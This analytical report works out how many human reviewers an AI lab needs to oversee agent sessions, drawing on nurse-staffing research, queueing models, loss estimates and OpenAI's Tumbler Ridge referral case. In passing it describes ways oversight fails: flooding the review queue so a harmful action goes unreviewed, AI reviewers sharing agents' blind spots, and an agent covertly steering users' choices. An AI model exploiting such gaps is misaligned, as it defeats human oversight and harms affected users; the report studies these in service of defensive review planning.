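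Staffing ratios make sense as legal minimums because they are meant to prevent dangerously low staffing, and an inspector can check a ratio far more easily than a square-root formula. They are less suitable for a lab's own planning. If a lab works out a figure such as "one reviewer per 1,000 agent sessions" when it is small and keeps using it, it will hire too many people as it grows. A new specialist team that adopts a large team's figure will have too few reviewers.

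### Surges

The square-root rule covers ordinary random variation but not surges, when outputs arrive together for a common reason. For example, an update to a monitor may make it flag ten times as many sessions overnight.

Naito mentions a surge of this kind at the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. The office normally gets about 30,000 applications a month, so random variation would be a few hundred.

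A team works through a surge with whatever capacity its normal work leaves over:

$$\text{time to clear} = \frac{\text{reviewer-hours of backlog}}{\text{spare reviewer-hours per week}}$$

The 5,000 flags in Pistillo and colleagues' imagined incident would take 1,667 reviewer-hours at 20 minutes each. A team of 13 with a load of 10 has three reviewers to spare, or about 112 hours a week, and would need almost 15 weeks to clear the backlog. With 11 reviewers it would need 44 weeks. The team of 1,032 would need about a week and a half. Small teams are therefore slow to recover from a surge even when their ordinary waiting times are short.

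Keeping enough permanent reviewers for the largest imaginable surge would be wasteful. A lab could instead train engineers to help, postpone random checks for a few weeks, or pause the agents that produce the flags. The ward simulation gives some reason to be careful about borrowed staff, who were often unavailable and were assumed to work less efficiently. Engineers are also likely to be busiest during an incident, which is when the reviewers would need them. A lab that relies on engineers should practise calling them in and measure their detection rate with seeded errors.

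### When coverage sets the number

For rare but urgent outputs, the number of reviewers depends on the hours the lab wants to cover and hardly at all on the workload. For example, OpenAI's 1,000 or so moderate-severity alerts in five months come to under seven a day. At an hour each, they would occupy about one and a half full-time people, including the uplift.

Suppose, however, that a lab with this many alerts wants someone on duty at all times. One post filled around the clock takes

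$$\frac{168}{37.5} \times 1.22 \approx 5.5$$

whole-time equivalents, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job covers 37.5 of them, less leave and sickness. (This is an illustration and not a description of OpenAI's rota.) The person on duty would spend only about 27 per cent of the time on alerts. If the lab wants two people on duty, so that they can consult each other and take breaks, it needs 11.

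A single post would still be enough as alerts increased, up to a point. With a margin factor of 1, the square-root rule calls for one person as long as the load is below about 0.38, which is nine hour-long alerts a day. Above that, the workload begins to determine how many people are needed. In general, a lab should calculate the numbers it needs for coverage and for workload, and use the larger.

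The federal minimum for registered nurses in American nursing homes is also a coverage rule, since it is the same no matter how many residents a home has. Such rules burden small institutions most, and a small AI lab would likewise pay far more per alert for night cover than a large one.

Whether night cover is worth the cost depends on what the person on duty could prevent. If the lab staffs the post only from nine to five on weekdays, an alert at five on Friday waits 64 hours. That delay may be harmless if the agent's session is over and its changes are easy to undo, but it is much too long if the agent is still running with access to live systems. The lab could avoid night staffing by having software suspend the session automatically until people can investigate in the morning, but this would interrupt some work. An on-call rota is also cheaper than a night shift, but if alerts arrive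 evenly, about five a day fall outside office hours, and few people could put up with that for long.

### Each review delays the next

So far, the lab has had a fixed set of outputs to review and has chosen the number of reviewers. In content moderation, companies often have a fixed number of moderators instead and choose which posts to send them. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month.

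Platforms typically use software to estimate how harmful each post is. The software removes posts that score above a fixed threshold, keeps those below a second, lower one and sends the rest to human moderators. Lykouris and Weng object that these thresholds don't change with the length of the queue. When many borderline posts arrive or few moderators are at work, the queue grows so long that decisions come too late. At quiet times, moderators have nothing to do while the software makes mistakes they could have corrected.

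Sending an output to review delays the outputs behind it in the queue. If one reviewer has 30 outputs waiting, putting another 20-minute review at the front delays each of them by 20 minutes, or ten hours in total. An estimate that counts only the reviewer's 20 minutes leaves out this delay.

In their model, posts of different types arrive one after another, and the number of available reviewers changes over time. A post does harm for as long as people can see it, and stops mattering after a certain lifetime. The software makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post and then decides whether to put it in the review queue. Their rule for this decision, slightly simplified, is to send the post to review if

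$$w\, r\, \ell > q$$

where *r* is the loss per hour that the platform expects if it relies on the software's decision, *ℓ* is the post's lifetime in hours, *q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and *w* is a weight that the platform chooses. With *w* at 1, a post with an expected loss of 0.5 an hour and a lifetime of 24 hours scores 12. It goes to review if fewer than 12 similar posts are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the next post comes from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

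Lykouris and Weng prove that if a platform relies only on software, or sends every post to people, its avoidable loss can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. Their rule limits this growth to the square root of that lifetime, and no fixed rule of this general kind can do fundamentally better. If the longest lifetime becomes 100 times as long, the loss can therefore grow 100-fold under the first two policies and about tenfold under theirs. In their simulations, the rule clearly outperformed methods that ignore the queue.

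In their model, the software learns only from posts that people review, so its mistakes on a type of post that it always handles alone may never be detected. They therefore occasionally prioritize a post because the software would learn from its review, with at most one such post in the queue at a time. Random checks of a lab's lowest tier have a similar purpose.

The model assumes that human reviewers always see how harmful a post is. If reviewers notice only 60 per cent of faults, sending them an output prevents less harm but delays the other outputs just as much, so the lab should send fewer outputs to review than the rule implies.

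Under this rule, the longer the queue, the worse an output has to look before a person sees it. This gives a lab a reason for caution that a social media platform may not have. A malfunctioning agent that triggers thousands of flags would make its own later sessions less likely to be reviewed, and someone could flood the queue on purpose to hide a harmful action. Irreversible actions that require approval should be exempt from the rule, and the lab could limit how many places in the queue each agent's outputs take up. For the remaining investigations, a rule that responds to the queue is probably better than a fixed threshold. A threshold that stays high for weeks is also a sign of understaffing rather than bad luck, which helps the lab decide when to hire.

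### The team that reads ChatGPT's most disturbing conversations

A growing backlog of conversations is worse than a backlog of code, because someone may be in danger before anyone reads the conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

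OpenAI agrees that the team is small. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it says that software picks out users who are planning to harm others and sends their conversations to "a small team" that can take action, such as banning the account. *Our commitment to community safety* also says that OpenAI revokes access when it detects that someone may be planning violence.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, without a breakdown. The count is a poor guide to workload because most conversations that people read presumably don't lead to a referral. If one in 50 does and each takes 20 minutes to read, 200 referrals imply 10,000 conversations and about eight full-time readers. If one in 500 does, the team needs 83. A lab that publishes the number of referrals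 should also publish how many conversations were waiting and for how long, which would show whether the team was large enough.

The workload also depends on what the company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigations team used to look for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. When a company starts looking for distressing conversations, the workload jumps at once because none were being sent for review before, and the reviewers it hired for fraud may not be suited to the new work.

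Hiring is only one way to deal with such a backlog. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it was working on automated ways to intervene earlier when someone fixates on violence, including letting ChatGPT end the conversation. It also plans for ChatGPT to answer more cautiously when recent conversations contain warning signs. These measures don't have to wait for a human reviewer, so delays in review become less dangerous. They can't replace the reviewer's judgement about whether to call the police, and each warning sign added to the software may produce more conversations for people to check.

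### Growth

A lab that staffs correctly for today's load may be short of reviewers within a year. Naito, who holds that review is substantive only while the load fits into the reviewers' available time, examines how long that can last when the load grows by a percentage each year and hiring adds a fixed number of people. The growth of the load combines two rates:

$$1 + g = (1 + g_V)(1 + g_L)$$

where *g* is the yearly growth of the load, *g*ᵥ (written with a capital V in the equation) that of the volume and *g*ₗ (with a capital L) that of the minutes per output. If volume grows by 25 per cent and each output takes 4 per cent longer, the load grows by 30 per cent.

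The load overtakes the team after *t* years, where

$$(1+g)^t = s(1+at)$$

Here *s* is the team's initial capacity divided by its initial load, and *a* is the yearly hiring as a share of the original team. If a team starts with 25 per cent more capacity than it needs and its load grows by 30 per cent a year, it has enough capacity for ten months without hiring. Adding a tenth of its original size every year extends this to about 16 months, but compound growth always overtakes steady hiring eventually.

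Doubling the team only postpones that point. Without further hiring, the time gained is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

which is 2.6 years at 30 per cent growth. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load gains only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective: halving the rate from 30 to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time that is left, however large the team is.

AI labs face much faster growth than that. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Measured from the middle of 2024, this is about sixfold growth a year. If people reviewed all of the code with the same effort per line, doubling the number of reviewers would be enough for about five months at that pace, and the 95 per cent cut would gain about 20 months instead of 11 years. A team that needed ten reviewers in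 2024 would now need 450 for the same number of engineers.

No lab is likely to hire at that rate, and Anthropic's Claude Code team instead uses software to review much of its code. The figure also measures the amount of code, not the work of reviewing it, and some of the extra code may be tests or routine changes that take little time to check. Some kinds of review, such as random checks, also hardly grow with output.

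When the load is growing, a lab also has to hire earlier. If it takes six months to recruit and train a reviewer, the lab should plan for the load it expects in six months. At 30 per cent growth a year, that load is 14 per cent higher than today's. At sixfold growth a year, it is nearly two and a half times as high, and the forecast is so uncertain that the lab can't rely on hiring alone.

One objection to Naito's argument is that AI tools also make reviewers faster. If capacity grows by at least the same percentage each year as the load, the team never falls behind. Naito accepts the mathematics but treats AI assistance as a one-time gain of limited size, because an accountable person still has to check what the assistant concludes. For an AI lab, the main question is whether new tools keep raising capacity. If a new model lets reviewers get through twice as many sessions at the same detection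 rate, their capacity has doubled. The lab can test this with seeded errors each time it introduces a new tool. If reviewers work twice as fast but catch half the proportion of faults, they find no more faults per hour than before.

Instead of speeding up review, an institution can limit what it accepts. Naito proposes using the score based on countable features to cap the total accepted in a given period. In an analysis based on assumed growth rates, the cap delays when load exceeds capacity by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. This advantage disappears in most simulated cases if the cap's effect fades within about six years.

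Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit. A lab is in a better position because it decides how many agents it runs and what they are allowed to do. It can limit the number of sessions that need review to what its reviewers can handle, and let the rest wait. This slows work, so managers will be under pressure to raise the limit or to review a smaller share.

A lab that tracks only the number of faults its reviewers find can easily miss a fall in the share of outputs they review. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are faulty, and a team can review 1,000 outputs a week and notices 60 per cent of the faults in them. When the agents produce 1,000 outputs a week, the team finds six faults and misses four. When they produce 10,000 and the team reviews a random 1,000, it still finds six, but 94 get through. The lab should therefore report the share of outputs reviewed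 in each tier alongside the number of faults found, and decide in advance how low that share may fall before it hires more people or runs fewer agents.

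## Putting a value on the errors that review misses

To set the minimum share of outputs that people review, a lab has to compare the cost of reviewers with the harm from missed errors. Hospitals face the same choice when they decide how many nurses to employ, and researchers have estimated the benefits of extra nurses relative to their cost.

### The cost of saving a life

Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond ratios*, added deaths and costs to the simulation of 81 English wards. They compared the same low, standard and high levels of permanent staffing. The simulation gave how many days each ward would be short of nurses, and a long-running study at one of the hospitals had estimated how such days affected patients' risk of death and length of stay. The researchers used both to calculate the deaths and extra days in hospital at each staffing level. They priced each extra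 day at £337 and divided the difference in cost between levels by the difference in deaths.

| Change in permanent staffing | Patients admitted per life saved | Staff cost per life saved | Net cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to standard | 361 | £21,766 | £13,117 |
| Standard to high | 665 | £19,437 | £8,653 |

(The net cost subtracts the value of shorter stays. Both rows assume that temporary staff are as hard to find as they were at one of the hospitals.)

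The main uncertainty is how much short staffing increases deaths. If the effect is at the low end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, the net cost of moving from standard to high staffing rises to about £27,000 per life saved. If the effect is at the high end, the net cost falls to about £4,900.

A newer study with far more data reached a similar figure. Saville and colleagues estimated that eliminating days of below-average staffing in their four English trusts would cost £197 per admission and prevent 6,527 of 31,885 deaths, which works out to £18,930 in staff costs per life saved. Each person saved would gain the equivalent of 6.82 years in full health on average, at a cost of £2,778 per year gained. The body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service regards anything under £10,000 per year gained as exceptional value.

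Saville and colleagues also found that hospitals would save money overall if the savings from shorter stays were included. This finding is less certain because it relies on an estimate that stays were 69 per cent longer when a patient's first five days were all short-staffed, a very large effect to attribute to staffing. The study is observational, and a review of 23 earlier economic studies found a moderate or high risk of bias in every one.

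Two of the detailed results are relevant to a lab. Filling the gaps with agency nurses instead of permanent staff would save 62 per cent fewer lives, at £49,887 per life even if the agency nurses cost no more. Ending short staffing only for the most acutely ill patients would cost £9,848 per healthy year, over three times the cost per healthy year of ending it for everyone. The researchers suggest that the sickest patients may have less to gain. A lab that reviews only its most dangerous outputs could make a similar mistake if reviewers rarely notice the faults in them.

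This kind of analysis can also suggest that hiring more staff isn't worth the cost. *Cost-effectiveness of recommended nurse staffing levels for short-stay skilled nursing facility patients*, an older study of American nursing homes, estimated that meeting recommended staffing minimums would cut the share of patients sent to hospital within 30 days from 16 to 14.7 per cent. That benefit alone was unlikely to justify the cost, except in homes that sent unusually many patients to hospital.

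Such estimates are possible because hospitals record every death, whether or not anyone links it to a nurse shortage, so researchers can compare death rates without tracing individual lapses. A short-staffed shift mostly harms patients on one ward, so the total harm is the sum of many separate harms, and the average is fairly stable over years of records. In Saville and colleagues' analysis of permanent staffing for all patients, the result depended most on how long survivors were assumed to live. Assuming they were all over 80 only doubled the cost per healthy year.

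### The break-even test

A lab can compare costs and benefits for a single output. Reviewing it is worthwhile if

$$c < p \times d \times L$$

where *c* is now the cost of the review, *p* is the chance that the output is faulty, *d* is the detection rate and *L* is the loss that finding the fault would prevent. Suppose that a 20-minute review costs £20, one output in 10,000 is faulty and reviewers notice 60 per cent of faults. The review breaks even at a loss of

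$$L = \frac{20}{0.0001 \times 0.6} \approx £333{,}000$$

If a typical fault does less damage than that, the lab should spend the money elsewhere. The break-even loss changes in proportion to how rare the fault is and how hard it is to notice:

| Fault rate | Break-even loss if reviewers notice 60 per cent | Break-even loss if they notice 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £3,300 | £25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £33,000 | £250,000 |
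| 1 in 10,000 | £333,000 | £2.5 million |

The loss in the formula is only the part that review can prevent. When a reviewer approves an action before it happens, that is normally the whole loss. An investigator who reads a session the next day may prevent only half of the damage, so the total loss would have to reach £667,000 before the review pays for itself. The £20 should also include the cost of false alarms and of delaying other outputs in the queue.

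The test works well for routine tasks with a known maximum loss. Suppose an AI system issues customer refunds of up to £500 and one in 100 is wrong. A review prevents at most £3 of loss on average, so a £20 review costs more than it saves. A three-minute check with the same hourly cost and detection rate would break even. The lab can run this test for each tier, review everything in the tiers that pass, and put their volumes and review minutes into the basic equation. The result is an economically justified number of reviewers, much as a hospital can calculate one for nurses.

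### When the loss could be almost anything

For an agent that writes software for millions of people or has access to live systems, the plausible loss from one fault may range from thousands of pounds to billions. Suppose a lab produces 100,000 outputs a week, with the same costs and fault rate as before. If a fault costs £10,000, each review is worth 60 pence and the lab should hire nobody. If a fault costs £1 billion, each review is worth £60,000. The lab should then review everything, which takes about 890 people, and probably pay for second and third opinions as well. The staffing estimate therefore runs from zero to more than 890 people, which is too wide a range to budget from.

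Averaging the possible losses doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that nearly all faults cost £10,000 and a few cost £1 billion. The average reaches the break-even point of £333,000 when about one fault in 3,100 costs £1 billion. This lab has roughly 520 faults a year, so at that rate it would lose £1 billion about once every six years. To be 95 per cent sure that the true rate was lower, it would need about 9,300 faults without such a loss, which would take 18 years. The lab will have replaced its models many times by then.

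Statisticians call a distribution of losses heavy-tailed when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *x*₀ is the smallest loss and a lower *α* means a heavier tail. The average loss is *αx*₀/(*α* − 1) if *α* is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With a smallest loss of £1,000 and an *α* of 2, half of all faults cost less than about £1,400 and the average is £2,000. With an *α* of 1.1, half cost less than about £1,900, but the average is £11,000. With an *α* of 1, half cost less than £2,000 and there is no finite average at all.

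Two labs could therefore see almost the same faults day to day and have very different average losses. No real loss is infinite, but when *α* is 1 or less, the average depends on the largest loss that could happen. A lab can't learn the size of that loss from its past incidents, which probably don't include one that large. Nobody has enough data to say what *α* would be for faults in AI systems, though a low value is plausible for software that a great many people use.

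### Repeated faults and undiscovered ones

The break-even test also treats errors in different outputs as independent, but one flaw in a model can cause the same fault in many sessions. If a flaw affects one session in 10,000 and the lab runs a million sessions, about 100 will contain the fault. The total loss may then be a hundred times the loss from one session, or more if the faults make each other worse.

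Repetition also makes faults easier to find. If the flaw causes *K* faulty sessions and reviewers read a random share *r* of all sessions, the chance that they notice it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - rd)^K$$

With 100 faulty sessions, a 60 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent review rate, that chance is 95 per cent. If the lab can then correct the flaw everywhere, reviewing one session in 20 achieves most of what reviewing them all would. If the fault is harder to recognise and the detection rate is 8 per cent, the chance falls to 33 per cent. If no reviewer would recognise the fault, reading more sessions doesn't help. Even if a reviewer does catch the fault, most of the damage may already have been done.

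Correlation also makes clean results less reassuring. Chatrath and colleagues, who calculated how much human review clinical AI agents need, warn that cases from the same patient, customer or site are not independent, and that repeated runs of one task don't count as new cases. Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 outputs, ten from each of 30 customers. If each customer's outputs are either all sound or all faulty, the lab has only 30 independent observations. It can rule out a fault rate above about 10 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent outputs would allow.

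Some faults go unnoticed. A wrong figure in a report may lead to a poor decision that nobody connects with the report, and a security hole may stay open for years before someone uses it. A lab's incident records leave out such faults, which may do more or less harm than the recorded ones. Seeded errors can measure what share of faults reviewers miss, but not how much harm the missed ones do, because a planted fault never does any. Hospital death rates reflect the effects of poor care even when nobody noticed that the care was poor, but AI labs have no equivalent measure.

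The harm from bad nursing arguably has no clear limit either. A hurried nurse can pass on an infection that spreads through a ward, and an injury to a baby can require a lifetime of care. Saville and colleagues also left out some costs of short staffing, such as burnout and resignations.

This is all true, but the hospital calculation only requires an average that no single event dominates, even if the harm from one lapse has no limit. If an outbreak had killed 30 more patients in Saville and colleagues' study, total deaths would have risen by 0.1 per cent. By contrast, a single AI fault could plausibly do more harm than all of a lab's other faults combined. The difference is one of degree, however. Errors in a refund system are easier to value than errors on a hospital ward, and hospitals that share staffing software are exposed to repeated faults much as an AI lab is.

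### Staffing without an estimate of the loss

If a lab can't estimate the loss, it can limit how often the worst outcomes happen. Chatrath and colleagues include this option in READY, their method for finding the cheapest oversight that meets a reliability target. A company can declare a risk tolerance, and READY then excludes any oversight policy that exceeds it. The tolerance can limit either the probability of a named severe event or the Conditional Value at Risk, which is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1 per cent.

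The limit on a named event is more useful to a lab, because Conditional Value at Risk still requires the size of the largest losses. Suppose a lab's agents propose a million actions a year, ten of which would cause a severe event, and reviewers notice 60 per cent of the dangerous actions they check. If the lab will tolerate five severe events a year, people have to review a random 83 per cent of the actions. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 142 people before any allowance for leave. If the lab will tolerate only three, adding reviewers who work singly cannot meet the limit, because four severe events would get through even if people reviewed every action. The lab would have to improve detection or get its agents to propose fewer dangerous actions.

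This approach assumes that the lab can name the severe events in advance and knows how common they are. Chatrath and colleagues held back 375 cases to test each system. Finding no severe events in a sample of that size would rule out only rates above 0.8 per cent, or 8,000 in a million. The tolerance is also a moral choice, and someone has to defend accepting five severe events a year.

Another option is to have people review every output in a named class, such as payments above a certain amount or changes to access permissions. The lab can then calculate the number of reviewers from the volume of these outputs and the standard time per review, without estimating a fault rate or the loss from a missed error. Anthropic classed 0.8 per cent of the tool calls it studied as irreversible. If a lab's agents made a million calls a week and each approval took five minutes, approving the irreversible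 ones would take 667 reviewer-hours, or about 18 people. This resembles the hospital practice of assigning a nurse to watch certain patients constantly. The lab has to assume that the most harmful outputs fall within the class and that reviewers can recognise them. Reviewers will look at every output in the class, but they may still catch only 8 per cent of the errors.

A lab can also restrict what its systems may do without review, so that the loss has a known maximum. The £500 limit on refunds is an example. Such limits can make the break-even test usable again even when losses are heavy-tailed. For a Pareto distribution with an *α* of ½, a limit that stops every loss at *M* brings the average to

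$$2\sqrt{x_0 M} - x_0$$

With a smallest loss of £1,000 and a limit of £1 billion, the average loss is about £2 million, far above the break-even point of £333,000. With a limit of £1 million, the average is about £62,000, which is below that point, so the lab can justify leaving those outputs unreviewed.

The limit must cover all sessions together as well as each one. If a thousand sessions repeat the same mistake, each can lose £500 without breaking a £500 limit, and the total loss is £500,000. Software outside the model also has to enforce the limit, since a faulty agent may not restrain itself. Limits are fairly easy to enforce on money, deleted records or the number of emails sent. They are much harder to enforce on a leaked secret or a security hole in a widely used program, where a small action can do unlimited damage. Restrictions also make agents less useful, and the budget for reviewers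 doesn't include that loss of usefulness.

The best order is probably to limit losses with software where possible, then require review of every output in the classes that remain dangerous. A limit on severe events is most useful as a check on the result, because the lab will seldom know how often they occur well enough to calculate staffing from that frequency.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

All of these methods assume that an organisation acts on what its reviewers find. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that software had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it and considered referring it to the police, but had not identified "credible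 and imminent planning". According to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026), OpenAI's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

The reviewers apparently disagreed. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. The Next Web (2026) reports that some recommended it but the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia makes the same allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

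The break-even test leaves out this step. A fuller version of the value of a review is

$$p \times d \times a \times L$$

where *a* is the chance that the organisation takes the action that would prevent the loss. More reviewer-hours let people read more conversations and may raise the detection rate, but they don't change *a*. In this case the software flagged the account, people read the conversations, and the dispute was about whether to call the police. Hiring more reviewers would not by itself have settled it.

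More staff might have helped in one way, by giving investigators time to look for the shooter's second account. OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed that account, and O'Leary says the company discovered it only after the shooter's name became public. Looking for such accounts is mainly a job for software, though. It is uncertain what the police would have done with a referral. According to AP, they already knew the shooter from earlier contacts over mental health.

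OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to make a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account today. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for all AI companies instead of letting each set its own.

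A lower threshold can also do harm. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many of its referrals led to arrests or charges. One referral led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. The farmer, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. To choose a threshold, a company has to weigh the violence that referrals might prevent against the harm to people who would never have hurt anyone. It has to choose the threshold before it can calculate how many reviewers it needs, because the threshold affects how many cases need careful assessment.

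The case also shows how hard it is to value a loss even after it has happened. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims against the company and Altman. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss lawsuits by victims and families, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them. The amount OpenAI will eventually pay is therefore unknown, and it would not measure what the families have lost. A lab that used its expected legal costs as *L* would be valuing the harm to itself rather than the harm to the people affected.

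A lab can at least measure how often it acts on its reviewers' findings. It should record each recommendation to escalate, who decided on it, how long the decision took and the reasons for it. If managers reject half of the recommendations that later prove right, review prevents only half as much harm as the break-even test implies, however many reviewers the lab employs.

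## A complete estimate for a hypothetical lab

Suppose a lab runs 2 million agent sessions a week and wants to know how many reviewers to employ. The 37.5-hour week and the 22 per cent uplift are the hospital figures used earlier. Every other input is invented, so the answer only illustrates the method.

### From sessions to people

The lab has three review tiers. One person reads each session in a small random sample of the routine and elevated tiers, and two people separately read every high-risk session.

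| Tier | Sessions a week | Review rate | Readers | Minutes per reading | Reviewer-hours | People to employ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,900,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 6 | 95 | 4.8 |
| Elevated | 95,000 | 2% | 1 | 20 | 633 | 31.7 |
| High-risk | 5,000 | 100% | 2 | 60 | 10,000 | 500.5 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | | | | 10,728 | 537 |

Reviewers spend 65 per cent of their paid week reviewing, or about 24.4 hours, and the rest on breaks, meetings and writing guidance. Training is already in the uplift, so the lab should not count it here as well. The number to employ is therefore

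$$\frac{10{,}728}{0.65 \times 37.5} \times 1.22 \approx 537$$

Each person employed supplies almost exactly 20 reviewer-hours a week, a little over half the hours the lab pays for. If the plan changes, dividing the extra weekly reviewer-hours by 20 gives roughly the number of extra people needed. The estimate leaves out managers and any margin for peaks.

This lab reads 7,850 sessions a week, or about 0.4 per cent of the total. Real labs read a far smaller share. Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic's rate of at most one transcript in a million, the hypothetical lab would read one or two sessions a week. Transcripts and sessions may not be the same unit, but the gap is so wide that the difference in units hardly matters.

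### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Reviewer-hours | People to employ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,728 | 537 |
| Routine review rate doubles to 0.1% | 10,823 | 542 |
| Elevated review rate doubles to 4% | 11,362 | 569 |
| Uplift rises to 30% | 10,728 | 572 |
| Reviewers spend half of their week reviewing | 10,728 | 698 |
| One reader per high-risk session | 5,728 | 287 |
| High-risk readings take 90 minutes | 15,728 | 787 |
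| Twice as many high-risk sessions | 20,728 | 1,037 |

High-risk sessions are only 0.25 per cent of the total but take 93 per cent of the review hours. Each one takes two hours to read. An elevated session takes 0.4 minutes on average, because reviewers read only one in 50, so a high-risk session takes 300 times as much reviewer time. The lab needs one more reviewer for every ten high-risk sessions added per week.

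The rule that separates elevated from high-risk sessions therefore matters more than anything else in the plan. If the lab changes it so that 1 per cent of elevated sessions (950) become high-risk, it needs 95 more people. Reversing the change saves 95 salaries, though the sessions themselves are the same either way. Reviewers often disagree about more than 1 per cent of cases, so the lab should settle the rule and test how consistently people apply it before debating the other inputs.

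The minutes per high-risk reading come next, since each extra minute adds about eight people. Suppose the lab times 62 readings and finds an average of 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 60. The average is then uncertain by 15 minutes, or 125 people, either way. This error soon shrinks once the team is at work, because with 10,000 readings a week it can estimate the average to within about a minute. But the logs record how long reviewers take, which may not be long enough for a proper review.

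Errors in two inputs can also multiply. If the lab knows only that it will have 3,500 to 7,000 high-risk sessions and that a reading takes 45 to 90 minutes, it could need anywhere from about 300 to 1,090 people. The lab could sensibly hire towards the lower end, measure both inputs for a month and then revise the plan, as long as it runs fewer high-risk sessions in the meantime.

### What the 537 people would find

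The routine tier gets 950 random reviews a week. If reviewers notice every fault and find none, the sample-size formula puts the fault rate at no more than roughly 0.3 per cent, so up to about 6,000 sessions a week could still be faulty. If reviewers notice only 60 per cent of faults, that number rises to about 10,000.

After 13 weeks in which reviewers find no faulty sessions, the limit falls from 6,000 faulty sessions a week to about 460, again assuming they catch every faulty session they read. A new model would reset the count. The lab could also lower the limit to about 600 a week by reading ten times as many routine sessions. That would take 43 more people, a modest addition to the 500 already on the high-risk tier.

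For the high-risk tier, suppose that one session in 100 has a serious fault, or 50 a week. With one reader per session, each noticing 60 per cent of faults, the lab would find 30 of them. Adding a second reader per session would find at most 12 more, and these second readings would take 250 people.

The same 250 people could instead read 50,000 more routine sessions a week. If one routine session in 1,000 is faulty and the detection rate is again 60 per cent, they would find 30 faults. But a fault in a high-risk session probably does much more harm, and a six-minute reading may well catch a smaller share of faults than an hour-long one, so the lab can't choose between the two uses by the number of faults found alone. If the lab keeps the second reader only for irreversible actions, and these occur in a fifth of high-risk sessions, it needs about 337 people.

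### Adding AI reviewers

The lab could have an AI model read the high-risk sessions first. Suppose it clears 4,000 of the 5,000. Two people still read each of the other 1,000, which takes 2,000 hours, and one person reads each of 300 cleared sessions chosen at random, which takes another 300 hours. With the other tiers unchanged, the total is 3,028 reviewer-hours, or about 152 people instead of 537.

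The lab can learn what the AI reviewer misses only from the 300 random readings, and these are weaker evidence than they look. If the AI reviewer cleared all 50 faulty sessions, human reviewers with a 60 per cent detection rate would find about two of them in a week's sample on average, and would have a 10 per cent chance of finding none. One week with no faults found is therefore barely enough to show that the AI reviewer works at all. After four such weeks, the lab can be fairly confident that fewer than about 17 faulty sessions a week get through. If it drops the sample to reduce staff by another 15 people, it loses this check.

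The AI reviewer may also be worst at spotting the faults that the lab's own agents make. Ghanem argues that models trained on similar data share blind spots, so a model tends to pass the same types of fault that a related agent tends to produce. If the AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of seeded errors but 40 per cent of the agents' own faults, it passes 20 of the 50 real faults instead of five.

Buying the AI reviewer from another company helps only partly, because companies train on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites a 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Conventional software checks, such as programs that scan code for memory errors, don't share a model's blind spots, but they find only the kinds of fault they were written to find.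 Ghanem recommends measuring the overlap again whenever either model changes.

As with random checks of the lowest tier, human reviewers should not know which sessions the AI reviewer has cleared. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of participants' choices were for the option that their AI agent was covertly promoting.

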